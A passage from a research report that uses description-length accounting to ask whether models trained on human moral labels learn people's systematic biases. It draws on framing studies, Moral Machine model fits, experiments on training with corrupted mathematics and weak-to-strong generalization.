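Each theory therefore leaves its own set of mismatches for B to explain. *OMIT the Action*, the benchmark mentioned earlier, gives a rough idea of how often theories disagree. It had a language model answer moral dilemmas as a utilitarian, a Kantian deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. In 218 of 657 dilemmas, at least two of the five consistently favoured opposite outcomes. A human label that favours either outcome in those dilemmas is a mismatch for at least one of them. The benchmark started from dilemmas chosen for their ambiguity,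 and a language model playing a Kantian may not reason as Kant would, so we shouldn't expect the theories to disagree in this way in a third of ordinary cases.

Almost no moral theory says that an act becomes wrong when someone describes it in terms of deaths instead of survivors. If a change of wording moves the share of "wrong" labels by 20 percentage points, any theory that ignores wording must mismatch at least 10 per cent of the labels across both wordings. It gives the same verdict both times, so even if it matches every label under one wording, it mismatches 20 per cent under the other. Critics of framing research reply that the two descriptions may not convey the same information. Readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. If so, they understand the facts differently under each wording, and some of the apparent mismatches disappear.

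In the original disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so a theory that requires maximising expected welfare permits either one. Under that theory, neither group's choices are mismatches. Alice still has to tell Bob what people chose, and she can use the wording of the options to do so in fewer bits, but she can't describe the pattern as a departure from T.

Experiments comparing moral judgements about people and machines raise the same question about what counts as a bias. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners, who will die unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Each participant read one of four versions. Among those who read about a human repairman, 71.1 per cent said diverting the train was permissible, and the share was the same among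 those who read about a repair robot. It fell to 61.8 per cent when the description added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. It was 62.9 per cent when the question was whether the engineers could permissibly program the robot to divert the train. The difference between 62.9 and 71.1 per cent was of borderline statistical significance.

Earlier studies had found that people judge robots and humans differently in some dilemmas, particularly where saving others requires using the victim as a means. In Chen and Xie's case, where the death is a side effect, judgements changed only when the description mentioned the people behind the machine. For a utilitarian this is a shared bias, because the same number of miners die in all four versions. Chen and Xie suggest that people may hold programmers to stricter standards because programmers decide in advance, with time to reflect.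 A moral theory could adopt that as a principle, but it would be harder to justify the lower approval of the programmed robot itself, since somebody must have programmed the other robot too. Either way, knowing which version a participant read saves only about 0.006 bits per label, so a 1,000-bit explanation would need about 160,000 labels to save as many bits as it adds.

The train case also shows why a single case can't decide between theories. A utilitarian theory mismatches 28.9 per cent of the repairman labels, and a theory that forbids all killing mismatches 71.1 per cent. If the mismatch rate is fitted separately for each theory, both need 0.87 bits per label, because the binary entropies H(0.289) and H(0.711) are equal. The code lengths differ only over many cases, when a theory's verdicts sort the labels into groups with different rates.

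### Do language models copy these biases or enlarge them?

Language models have shown some of the same patterns, often more strongly than people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with human participants. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that in the first experiment 285 people and the models responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no" even when a logically equivalent rewording made "no" mean the opposite. Both biases recurred in a second experiment with 474 people and in a third that used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

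*OMIT the Action* tested more cases and found that models chose inaction under both framings in 6 to 55 per cent of its 218 dilemmas. Larger models did this less often than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 11 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering also reduced the rate, although some models then began to favour action under both framings.

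In this benchmark, answering "no" always meant choosing inaction, so its score can't separate a preference for inaction from the preference for the word "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Choosing inaction twice also isn't a mistake on every theory. In one dilemma, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. Someone who thinks we shouldn't interfere in such matters could consistently refuse to ask the friend to do it and also refuse to stop him, whereas a utilitarian would have to prefer one outcome for the deer.

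Superficial features of the question affect models' answers in other ways. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier claims about those judgements don't stand. A learner describing such a model's judgements would need clauses about option names in its account of bias, and those clauses would be useless for describing people.

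Some comparisons exaggerate the difference between models and people. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri 2024) gave people and two versions of GPT-3.5 dilemmas in which the harm was either direct and personal, such as pushing someone off a bridge, or indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar. Both people and models approved less of personal harm, with an effect size (d) of 0.69 for people, 2.23 for one model and 12.11 for the other. But the human figure comes from 30 different people, and each model's figure comes from 30 runs of the same model. Repeated runs vary much less than people do, and d is the difference in averages divided by that variation, so a large d needn't mean a large difference in averages. Pushing someone is also a different act from diverting a boxcar, so on many deontological theories it isn't a bias to approve less of personal harm.

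In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only its initial training on text, one further trained as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, further trained on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no", while the other two did not. This suggests that the biases came from training the model to be a good assistant rather than simply from human writing. A human simulator should reproduce people's biases at their actual strength, so a model that exaggerates them, or has biases that people lack, has learned something other than how people judge.

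## What happened when such models were fitted to millions of moral choices?

Few experiments collect enough labels to show which description of human judgement is shorter, but the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, did. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report that it gathered 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted several short models and a neural network to the 15,226,477 choices in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. This is the nearest thing to a real run of the comparison, although none of their models is exactly T.

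Forty-two numbers describe each dilemma. Twenty give the characters on the left, twenty give those on the right, and the other two give the side the car is heading for and the state of the crossing signal. The twenty types of character include a man, a girl, a criminal, a female doctor and a dog. The label is the side a visitor chose to save.

The short models add up a value for each side. The larger the difference between the two values, the more likely people are to save the side with the higher one:

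P(save left) = e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

In the "utilitarian" model, a side's value is the sum of its characters' values, and the choices determine the value of each of the twenty types. The "deontological" model gives a side one penalty if the car can save it only by swerving and another if it is crossing illegally, regardless of which characters are on it. The hybrid model combines the two and has 22 parameters. The neural network uses the same information but has over 3,000 parameters and can combine the inputs in any way. It could, for example, assign a higher value to a girl on the left than to a girl on the right.

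Agrawal and colleagues trained each model on about 80 per cent of the choices and tested it on dilemmas not used in training. The last two "choice model" rows in this table come from their later revisions.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 2 | 63.0% | 0.94 |
| Utilitarian | 20 | 71.9% | 0.84 |
| Hybrid | 22 | 75.6% | 0.76 |
| Hybrid with six added features | 28 | 76.0% | 0.74 |
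| Final choice model | 211 | 76.8% | 0.72 |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% | 0.72 |

The figures in bits are converted from the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the model's log loss plus a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is tiny with this many choices. The published scores appear, from their size, to be averages per choice. If so, dividing them by 2 ln 2 gives bits per label.

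The ranking depends on the sample size. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports a preliminary study of 12,478,340 choices. The choice models did well on small samples and improved little with more data. The network did badly on small samples but overtook the choice models above about 100,000 choices, a sample size that few laboratory experiments reach. The crossover between a short model and a longer one that predicts better therefore occurs in real moral data.

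No model can get close to 100 per cent, because visitors who saw the same dilemma often disagreed. Predicting the majority's choice in every dilemma would be 80.4 per cent accurate, and even that figure is inflated, because the majorities are calculated from the same choices they are used to predict. Much larger networks don't seem to help. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a 104,000-parameter transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It reached 77.1 per cent on a different subset of the Moral Machine data.

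### Why compare a theory with a network?

Agrawal and colleagues argue that the usual way to improve a choice model, looking at the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from the data, fails when there are very many dilemmas. On average, the squared difference between a prediction and the data equals the squared difference between the prediction and the true choice rate, plus the variance of the noise. As the number of dilemmas grows, the most extreme noise gets larger, so more of the biggest differences are due to chance.

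They therefore compared the choice model with the network's predictions instead of the data. The network makes errors too, but once these are smaller than the noise in the data, its predictions are closer to the true rates than the data are. Nobody can observe that point directly, so they assumed the network had reached it when it began to predict better than the choice model. They call the method scientific regret minimisation, because it penalises a model only for errors it could have avoided. In this report's terms, the method uses the network to separate bias from noise.

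The hybrid model's largest error was on a dilemma in which a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could instead swerve into a dog and three cats. Of the 649 people who judged this case, 99.4 per cent apparently let the car kill the four humans. The hybrid model predicted 11.5 per cent and the neural network 16.8 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues then found 44 very similar dilemmas, in which only 11.3 to 25.5 per cent of people chose to kill the humans. They concluded that the odd result was noise and that the model shouldn't be changed to fit it.

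Independent errors in the labels can't explain this result. If each person had a 17 per cent chance of choosing to kill the humans, the probability of 645 out of 649 doing so would be about 10^(−490). A recording fault or one visitor answering hundreds of times seems more likely, though the paper doesn't identify a cause.

MDL would also treat this dilemma differently than Agrawal and colleagues did. Encoding its labels with the network's prediction takes about 1,660 bits. Alice could instead list the dilemma as an exception with its own rate, which would take about 30 bits, plus 35 for the labels. The shortest description of the recorded choices therefore includes the fluke, and in general a learner that compresses faulty records will store some of the faults. Like other fixed exceptions with no pattern, the fluke doesn't affect which hypothesis wins.

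### What the choice model was missing

Many of the largest differences between the hybrid model and the network involved a human crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In the preliminary study's version of this dilemma, 77.9 per cent of people saved a pregnant woman crossing illegally in the car's path rather than a cat. The network predicted 79.7 per cent and the choice model 41.1 per cent. The choice model added the penalty for crossing illegally to the penalty for swerving, and together they outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. People seemed to follow a simpler rule, that humans come before animals whatever the signal shows.

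A second group of errors involved age, because people favoured the young more than the sum of the characters' values implied. Humans versus animals and old versus young are two of the six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers built into the dilemmas. The others are more versus fewer lives, fat versus fit, male versus female, and high versus low status. Adding one feature for each contrast closed more than half of the gap in bits between the hybrid model and the network. Giving the network the same six features improved its performance on small samples but not on large ones, so it could evidently learn them from the data when it had enough.

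The choice of features mattered more than their number. As a check, Agrawal and colleagues started with every pair and triple of the original inputs and used a statistical procedure to discard the useless ones. The remaining 181 features predicted choices less well than the 28-parameter model. A contrast such as old versus young depends on everyone present, so describing it in terms of individual characters would take combinations of at least twenty inputs. The earlier problem of choosing a language therefore also arises with real data.

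Three more rounds of revision added finer contrasts, such as doctors versus other people, and combined them with the crossing signal and the direction of the car. The resulting model has 211 weights and matches the network.

Some of the patterns found this way could still have been accidents of one data set, so Agrawal and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and ran three new experiments with 2,086 people recruited online.

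The first was that the rule that humans come before animals had a large exception for criminals, whom people protected much less. In the new experiment, the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, and a dog was on the other side. 65 per cent of people saved the human when it was a criminal, compared with 87 to 89 per cent when it was a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. The difference was significant in all 18 comparisons.

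The second concerned children who cross illegally. Adding an adult woman to each side shouldn't change the choice between a girl and an old woman, since the two adults cancel out. In the Moral Machine data, it did change the choice when the girl's side was crossing illegally. People blamed a child alone less than a child with an adult. In the experiment, three of four predicted differences were significant, and seven of eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none. However, the percentages in the preprint's table for the experiment run in the opposite direction from the original data, so either the column headings are swapped or the effect reversed.

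The third was about cases with no crossing signal. When the car was heading for someone people valued more, such as a woman when the alternative was a man, they treated her as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser. They treated a man in the same position more like an illegal crosser. In the experiment, 14 per cent saved him, below the halfway point of 25 per cent. All eight predictions of this kind held up.

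### The result in bits

With 15,226,477 labels, ½ log₂ n is 11.9 bits per parameter. As an illustration, suppose the network has 3,000 parameters. It then takes about 35,500 more bits to state than the hybrid model, so it must save at least 0.0023 bits per label to make up the difference. It actually saves about 0.038 bits per label, or about 580,000 bits over the whole data set, which makes its total description more than 500,000 bits shorter than the hybrid model's.

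With so much data, a model can also win by predicting each label only slightly better. A pattern that saved only 0.0023 bits per label would be undetectable in any ordinary experiment, yet here it would justify thousands of extra parameters. Agrawal and colleagues likewise object that AIC, on large data sets, favours the more complex model even when the gain per choice is trivial.

A penalty of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter is too large for neural networks. Under that penalty, the network should need about 760,000 labels to overtake the hybrid model, but it was already predicting better at around 100,000. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a prequential code would also count the network's poor early predictions. Suppose those predictions took an extra 0.1 bits per label for the first 100,000 labels. The network would then be 10,000 bits behind and would catch up after about 260,000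 more labels. The total of about 360,000 is still less than half of 760,000.

The rule assumes that each parameter has a separate effect on the predictions, so that the data fix it to within about 1/√n. In a network, many settings of the weights give the same predictions. For example, reordering the 32 units in a layer doesn't change the predictions, so specifying their order in this network's three layers alone wastes 353 bits. Other combinations of weights hardly affect the output, so Alice could state them very roughly.

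The final choice model does better still. Its 211 weights take about 2,500 bits, and defining its 21 contrasts might take another 840, if Alice uses two bits per contrast to place each of the twenty character types. By the same rule, the network takes about 35,800 bits, so the choice model is about 32,000 bits shorter with the same fit. Rounding in the published scores could hide a difference in fit of up to 11,000 bits, and a better code for the network could reduce this advantage much further.

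### Why this isn't yet a test of a moral theory

The "utilitarian" model describes people's values, because it learns from the labels how much they value each type of character. In the final choice model, a criminal's own value is slightly below zero, so adding a criminal to a group makes the group less worth saving, before other features are counted. Under T, everyone's welfare counts equally. A utilitarian might give a doctor extra weight because she will save others, but would have to argue for that weight instead of inferring it from people's choices.

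Such values also differ between populations. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a separate list of 24 weights to the choices from each of 137 countries. An impartial theory would use the same list for every country.

One model in the preliminary study by Agrawal and colleagues came closer to T. It gave every character, including animals, the same value, predicted 57.1 per cent of choices correctly, and needed about 0.94 bits per label. A model with one value for humans and another for animals reached 63.0 per cent, and the network reached 77.4 per cent. Letting the twenty values differ saved about 0.11 bits per label compared with equal values, enough to offset the 19 extra parameters within a thousand choices. Equal values with noise spread evenly around them therefore describe these labels poorly.

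But 57.1 per cent accuracy doesn't mean that 42.9 per cent of the labels are mismatches. When the car must hit either an old man or a boy and nothing else differs, a theory that counts lives equally permits both choices, so neither is a mismatch, as in the disease problem. Many of the dilemmas were designed to produce such ties, so a psychological model can predict people's choices much better than T in cases where T permits both. Counting that advantage as evidence of human bias would be misleading.

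In a proper test, researchers would fix T before looking at the labels, including the weight of a dog's life, whether breaking the law matters, and what happens in a tie. They would also write out B and P in full in the same language, and allow T separate mismatch rates for close cases. They would report the dilemmas with ties separately, and decide in advance how to handle records like those of the 645 people who apparently spared the dog and cats. None of this requires new data, since the Moral Machine choices are already public.

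### Gambles, kidneys and newer studies

Research on gambling already has a theory that doesn't need to be fitted to people's choices. This theory, expected value, says a gamble is worth the sum of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) compared it and many other models on 9,831 choices between pairs of gambles. Expected utility, which allows the value of an extra dollar to vary with the amount, predicted the majority's preference in 81.4 per cent of problems when a neural network learned the best curve for the value of money. A network with no built-in theory reached 84.8 per cent. As with the Moral Machine, theories devised by people tended to predict better than such networks on small samples and worse on large ones.

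Peterson and colleagues then built a model that switches between two curves for money and two for probability, depending on the pair of gambles. It reached 84.2 per cent and needed less data than the unconstrained network. The curves it learned closely resemble those of the classic theories. This is some evidence for descriptions like T+B, which keep a theory and add an account of when people depart from it. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists' theories may have stayed simple because the data sets were small.

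The number of labels from one person is usually below the crossover. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted separate models to each participant in the kidney experiments described earlier. Their own model first simplifies each feature, for instance by treating any number of dependants above zero as the same, and then adds up the results. In the larger experiment it was right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for a simple weighted sum and 86 per cent for a neural network. For one participant, the extra years a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependants. A weighted sum can't express a rule like that, even though the rule takes few bits to state.

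Other recent studies fit moral theories to choices without measuring the theories' length. Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, had people repeatedly divide harm between one person and a group of three, to separate utilitarian preferences from Rawlsian and Kantian ones. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* examines how experience changes people's reliance on each approach. When cost–benefit reasoning led to good results, the behaviour of 78.9 per cent of participants best fitted a model in which they learned which approach to trust. When following rules led to good results, only 19.0 per cent fitted that model, and most seemed to learn simply whether to act. A learner given information about a labeller's earlier experiences could therefore predict some mismatches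 that would otherwise look like noise.

Language models can now do some of the revising that Agrawal and colleagues did by hand. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025), the psychology-trained model Centaur picks out the choices that a simple model should have predicted, and a second language model rewrites the simple model to fit them. After five rounds, the best rewritten model predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. People were choosing between products rated by four experts, not making moral choices. But the rewritten models are short computer programs, so anyone who started from a moral theory could measure the length of each revision directly.

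## Do neural networks trained on faulty labels behave as the accounting predicts?

The crossover formula describes a learner that always chooses the shortest total description, but training may not lead a neural network to do this. If it does, the network should ignore unpredictable errors and learn errors that follow a pattern. The bits needed to describe the pattern should matter less as the number of labels grows. Researchers can test this most clearly by taking problems with known answers and choosing which errors to add to the labels.

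### Mathematics with wrong answers mixed in

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers from scratch on school mathematics. In the main corpus, 5,000 problems each appear once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing marks which is which. One problem is to expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solution contains a random slip and might end with 2x + 11. In another, the wrong solution to every problem of this type uses the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c, so the wrong answer here is 2x + 5.

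The obvious test compares the probability that a trained model gives to the correct solution with the probability it gives to one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this test is misleading when errors come in many forms. Suppose ten wrong answers are equally common, and a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong answer 5 per cent. The correct answer wins every comparison, even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore counts every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have produced:

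share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers)

A model that only reproduces frequencies now scores 50 per cent, however many wrong answers there are.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent. It scored 59.4 per cent on a second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. Comparing the correct answer with only the one wrong answer in the corpus would have raised the first figure to 77.6 per cent. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the models showed no preference, scoring between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent. Those figures cover only problems whose correct and wrong solutions are equally long, because the false rule tends to give shorter solutions and models tend to give shorter text a higher probability.

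Smaller models scored below 50 per cent on the main corpus even with random errors, from 18.6 per cent at 3.5 million parameters to 44.1 per cent at 26 million. A model that can't yet do the mathematics gives some probability to wrong answers whatever it trains on. In one check, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions scored 64.1 per cent, when a perfect model would have scored 100. So although a score above 50 per cent is evidence of a preference for correct answers, a lower score may only mean that the model is bad at mathematics, not that it prefers the errors.

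A learner that minimised code length perfectly would score 50 per cent in both versions of the corpus. Half the solutions are correct, so giving correct answers any other probability makes the solutions longer to encode. By a rough calculation, a probability of 59 per cent adds 0.024 bits per solution. These networks are therefore not ideal compressors, and they depart from the ideal in favour of correct answers only when the wrong ones are unpredictable.

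### The length of a false rule and the predictability of its errors

The first version of Krestnikov's paper explained the preference by description length. The rules of mathematics have a shorter description than a set of random errors, and a false system should lose more probability the longer its description is. Krestnikov built two experiments to show this, but neither did once the new measure replaced the pairwise one.

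In the first experiment, each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, picked at random. Increasing the number of rules from one to ten should have raised the share of correct answers, but it fell from 47.9 to 38.7 per cent. In the second, the false rule needed a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. The share of correct answers in the 86-million-parameter model was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent respectively, so it didn't rise with table length. The pairwise tests had shown a rise in both experiments only because any particular wrong answer became harder to predict.

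Krestnikov withdrew the claims that models' preference for correct answers grows with the description length of the false system, that this preference appears at every model size, and that models favour a consistent false rule over the correct one. The paper still offers compression as an interpretation, but none of the experiments measures it.

A further experiment varied how predictable the errors were. Each wrong answer was a correct product plus a number from a fixed table of ten. In one corpus, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which entry to add, and models could partly learn this. Two more corpora used the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn. For comparison, one corpus drew its errors at random, and another chose them by a formula involving every number in the problem, which no model managed to learn. Models with 474 million parameters gave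 these shares:

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share on the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a formula that no model learned | 54.8% |
| By one false rule throughout | 49.9% |
| By the sum of two last digits | 49.2% |
| By the sum of three last digits | 48.8% |
| By one last digit | 43.4% |

The contrast held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. At every size tested from 418 million parameters up, the share was between 54.5 and 56.8 per cent for random errors and between 43.1 and 44.7 per cent when one digit determined the error.

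These results fit the saving per label better than they fit L(B|T), the number of bits needed to state a bias. If each entry in a table is one of 18 possible numbers, a table of 64 entries takes 267 bits, or about 0.05 bits per solution in a corpus of 5,000. An error that could take any of 18 forms takes 4.2 bits every time it occurs. Even an ideal learner would barely react to the length of the table, so the table experiment was a weak test of MDL. The formula that no model learned is a better test, because it is short and determines every error exactly, yet the models scored the same as they did with random errors. The learner has to be able to use a pattern, as with the contents of the encrypted message in Xu, Zhao and colleagues' example.

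The score of 43.4 per cent is harder to interpret than the 54.9. When compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected, the correct answer still gets 65.1 per cent of the probability. Together with the 43.4, this implies that the model gave roughly 43 per cent to the correct answer, 23 per cent to the selected wrong answer and the remaining third to other wrong answers. Krestnikov warns that the models may simply have become less confident of the correct answer, and that the random and one-digit corpora didn't contain the same problems.

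Both accounts also leave one exception unexplained. When the false rule needed a table of only one number, the correct answer's share was 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and more than half at every smaller size. That rule is short and completely predictable, so the models should have learned it as readily as the correct one. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a false rule determine whether models favour the correct rule over it.

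Models also failed to favour the truth over consistent errors outside mathematics. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to one fixed scheme, in half of the training text. The trained models gave the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one only 46 to 49 per cent of the time. When a consistent false rule was more common than the correct one, the models followed the majority. When 60 per cent of mathematical solutions followed the false rule, a small model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs, and this rose to 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent of solutions followed the rule. Models could also follow the majority in cases like the surgeon's, where most labels depart from T even though T matches the labels overall.

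In all of these corpora, however, whether a given solution was correct was random, so at most the form of the error was predictable. A binary moral label can differ from T's verdict in only one way, so a learner can save bits only by predicting when the mismatches occur. Experiments in which one model learns from another's labels are closer to this case.

### Strong models trained on weak labels

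Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small models on a task, then trained larger "student" models on the small models' labels for new examples. The students often became more accurate than their supervisors. The paper reports how much of the gap each student recovered between its supervisor's performance and its own when trained on true labels. For example, an old image classifier was 56.6 per cent accurate. A stronger model reached 74.9 per cent with true labels and 64.2 per cent with the old classifier's labels, so it recovered 42 per cent of the gap. The largest students often recovered more than half the gap on 22 language tasks, but usually only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

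Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error while keeping the number of errors the same. In the simplest version, both supervisor and student were linear classifiers that judged answers to science questions from the internal features of a language model. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce every one of the supervisor's mistakes. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the errors were random flips instead, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

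They also combined noise with bias by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. The accounting predicts this result, because modeling the bias shortens the total description of the labels and modeling the noise does not.

In a test on full language models, all the errors were placed on the longest questions. The student models learned these errors much faster than they learned a real supervisor's. A rough calculation shows why a learner that compresses would tend to learn such errors. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong and all of them belong to the longest questions, one rule about length saves 0.72 bits per label. If stating the rule takes 17 bits, the figure used earlier for naming a feature and giving its strength, the savings would exceed that after about 24 labels.

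Students trained on labels with a real supervisor's errors often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the mistakes. The crossover formula would suggest this order, in which the general rule is learned first and the departures from it later. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training should reproduce the supervisor exactly.

In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. Students could then imitate the supervisor just by reading that sentence, and they recovered 0.2 per cent of the gap, compared with about 20 per cent on the original tasks. With an extra training term that rewards students for sticking to their own confident answers, recovery was about 80 per cent on the original tasks but about 5 per cent in this test.

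Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, which looks encouraging for T. But language models normally train on enormous amounts of human writing, not on the output of small classifiers. Burns and colleagues therefore expect human errors to be much easier for future models to imitate, and say their results may be too optimistic.

### Tolerance of random noise

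Networks can tolerate many random errors in their labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, and their network still got more than 90 per cent of new images right. About 11 of every 101 labels were correct, against about 10 for each wrong digit, so the correct label was still the most common one, although the network needed more data to detect it. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that with enough data certain networks can tolerate evenly spread errors in up to 90 per cent of labels when there are ten classes, and up to half when there are two. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that language models trained on four-digit addition memorised wrong answers but still computed the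 intermediate steps of the correct method, which resembles storing a rule with a list of exceptions. *Shape of Thought* (2025) trained a small language model on worked solutions written by a larger one. Making a quarter of these solutions completely flawed lowered the small model's accuracy by five percentage points, which left it about level with a model trained on correct solutions written by people. Wrong labels still do some damage, and *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a comparison in which they harmed fine-tuned language models more than typing or grammatical errors did.

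### When students copy systematic errors

Later work has mostly confirmed that students can outperform their supervisors. The research group EleutherAI had a model with half a billion parameters supervise one with eight billion and found consistent gains across 21 language tasks. But in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) found that their strong model learned to reproduce the weak one's mistakes, which limited its accuracy. They got better results by using the strong model's knowledge to refine the weak labels before training.

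Much of the recent theory studies linear models, where one can work out exactly which errors pass from supervisor to student. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student copies the supervisor's error along the directions in the data that the student learns, and greatly reduces the error along the others. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one, because the student inherits only the errors it can represent. A supervisor that makes more errors could be more useful if the student absorbs fewer of them.

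For moral labels, this would mean that the number of mismatches matters less than whether the learner can represent them. A language model trained on text about people's reluctance to kill by their own act can easily represent B in the running example. It is less likely to be able to represent whatever makes someone change their mind between Monday and Friday.

The result also depends on what the student already knows. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses how a student that is 60 per cent accurate can learn from a supervisor that is 70 per cent accurate and reach 75 per cent. It proposes that the two know different things, so the student can combine the supervisor's knowledge with its own. A student that makes the same errors as its supervisor has less to add. Language models already show several human biases, and if T is right, human labels and the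 model's own knowledge would tend to be wrong together on the cases those biases affect.

Other possible explanations are the student's greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely it fits the labels, and stopping its training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists these and adds the number of examples that the supervisor labels. No single mechanism seems to explain all the gains.

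Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors misled by a cue. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may come to rely on the background, and it then does badly on the minority of pictures that break the pattern. Let a be the minority's share in the supervisor's training data, b its share in the pictures that the supervisor labels for the student, and c its share in the final test. If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the error due to the cue is proportional to

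(c − a)² for the supervisor, and (b − a)² for the student

When b equals a, the student makes no error from the cue. But if a is 0.4, b is 0.1 and c is 0.5, the student's error from the cue is nine times the supervisor's, and the student can still do worse overall than the supervisor, however many labels it gets.

Their experiments on four sets of images agreed with the theory. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced pictures, students gained from equally unbalanced pictures, and the gain shrank as the students' pictures became more balanced. Collecting more of the rare cases may therefore not correct a bias, because the supervisor labels those cases too. If labellers judge everyday cases well and sacrificial dilemmas badly by T's standard, adding dilemmas could give a network more of their errors to learn. The analogy is loose, because the supervisors in the theory err only from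 having too little data, whereas human biases may remain even with enough data. Retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident improved its accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

Some kinds of error also pass from the labels to the trained model more easily than others. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), a large language model marked the names in a set of texts and a smaller model learned from its labels. The larger model had erred in the same place in about 80 per cent of cases where the smaller model missed a name or marked only part of it, and in 55 per cent of cases where the smaller model put a name in the wrong category. Some of this overlap is probably due to the same passages being difficult for both models, rather than to copying.

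### Can these tasks stand in for moral judgement?

Four of the 22 language tasks that Burns and colleagues used come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements with separate sets on justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism. Their graphs identify tasks only by random numbers, so readers can't tell which results are for the moral tasks. Those results would be hard to interpret anyway, because the "true" labels in ETHICS are themselves human judgements, and a student could score perfectly by copying a bias that all the labellers share. Burns and colleagues also state that their plan for using this kind of training assumes that nobody has to settle hard philosophical questions about human values first.

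An experimenter could still choose a T and use its verdicts as the answer key. That would show whether a network's answers on new cases follow T or the labellers, and whether the network drops the unpredictable mismatches between the labels and T, as the students in these experiments did. But it couldn't show whether the network had moved towards the moral truth, because a utilitarian and a Kantian would mark the same answers differently.

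Agreement among labellers can't replace a missing answer key. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which five people gave perfectly consistent labels that were only 60 per cent accurate. The researchers could tell because they knew the right answers. With moral labels, the same agreement would look like a well-established fact about right and wrong. Krestnikov's corpora with a consistent false rule present a similar difficulty, because both systems were internally consistent and nothing in the text showed which one was correct mathematics.

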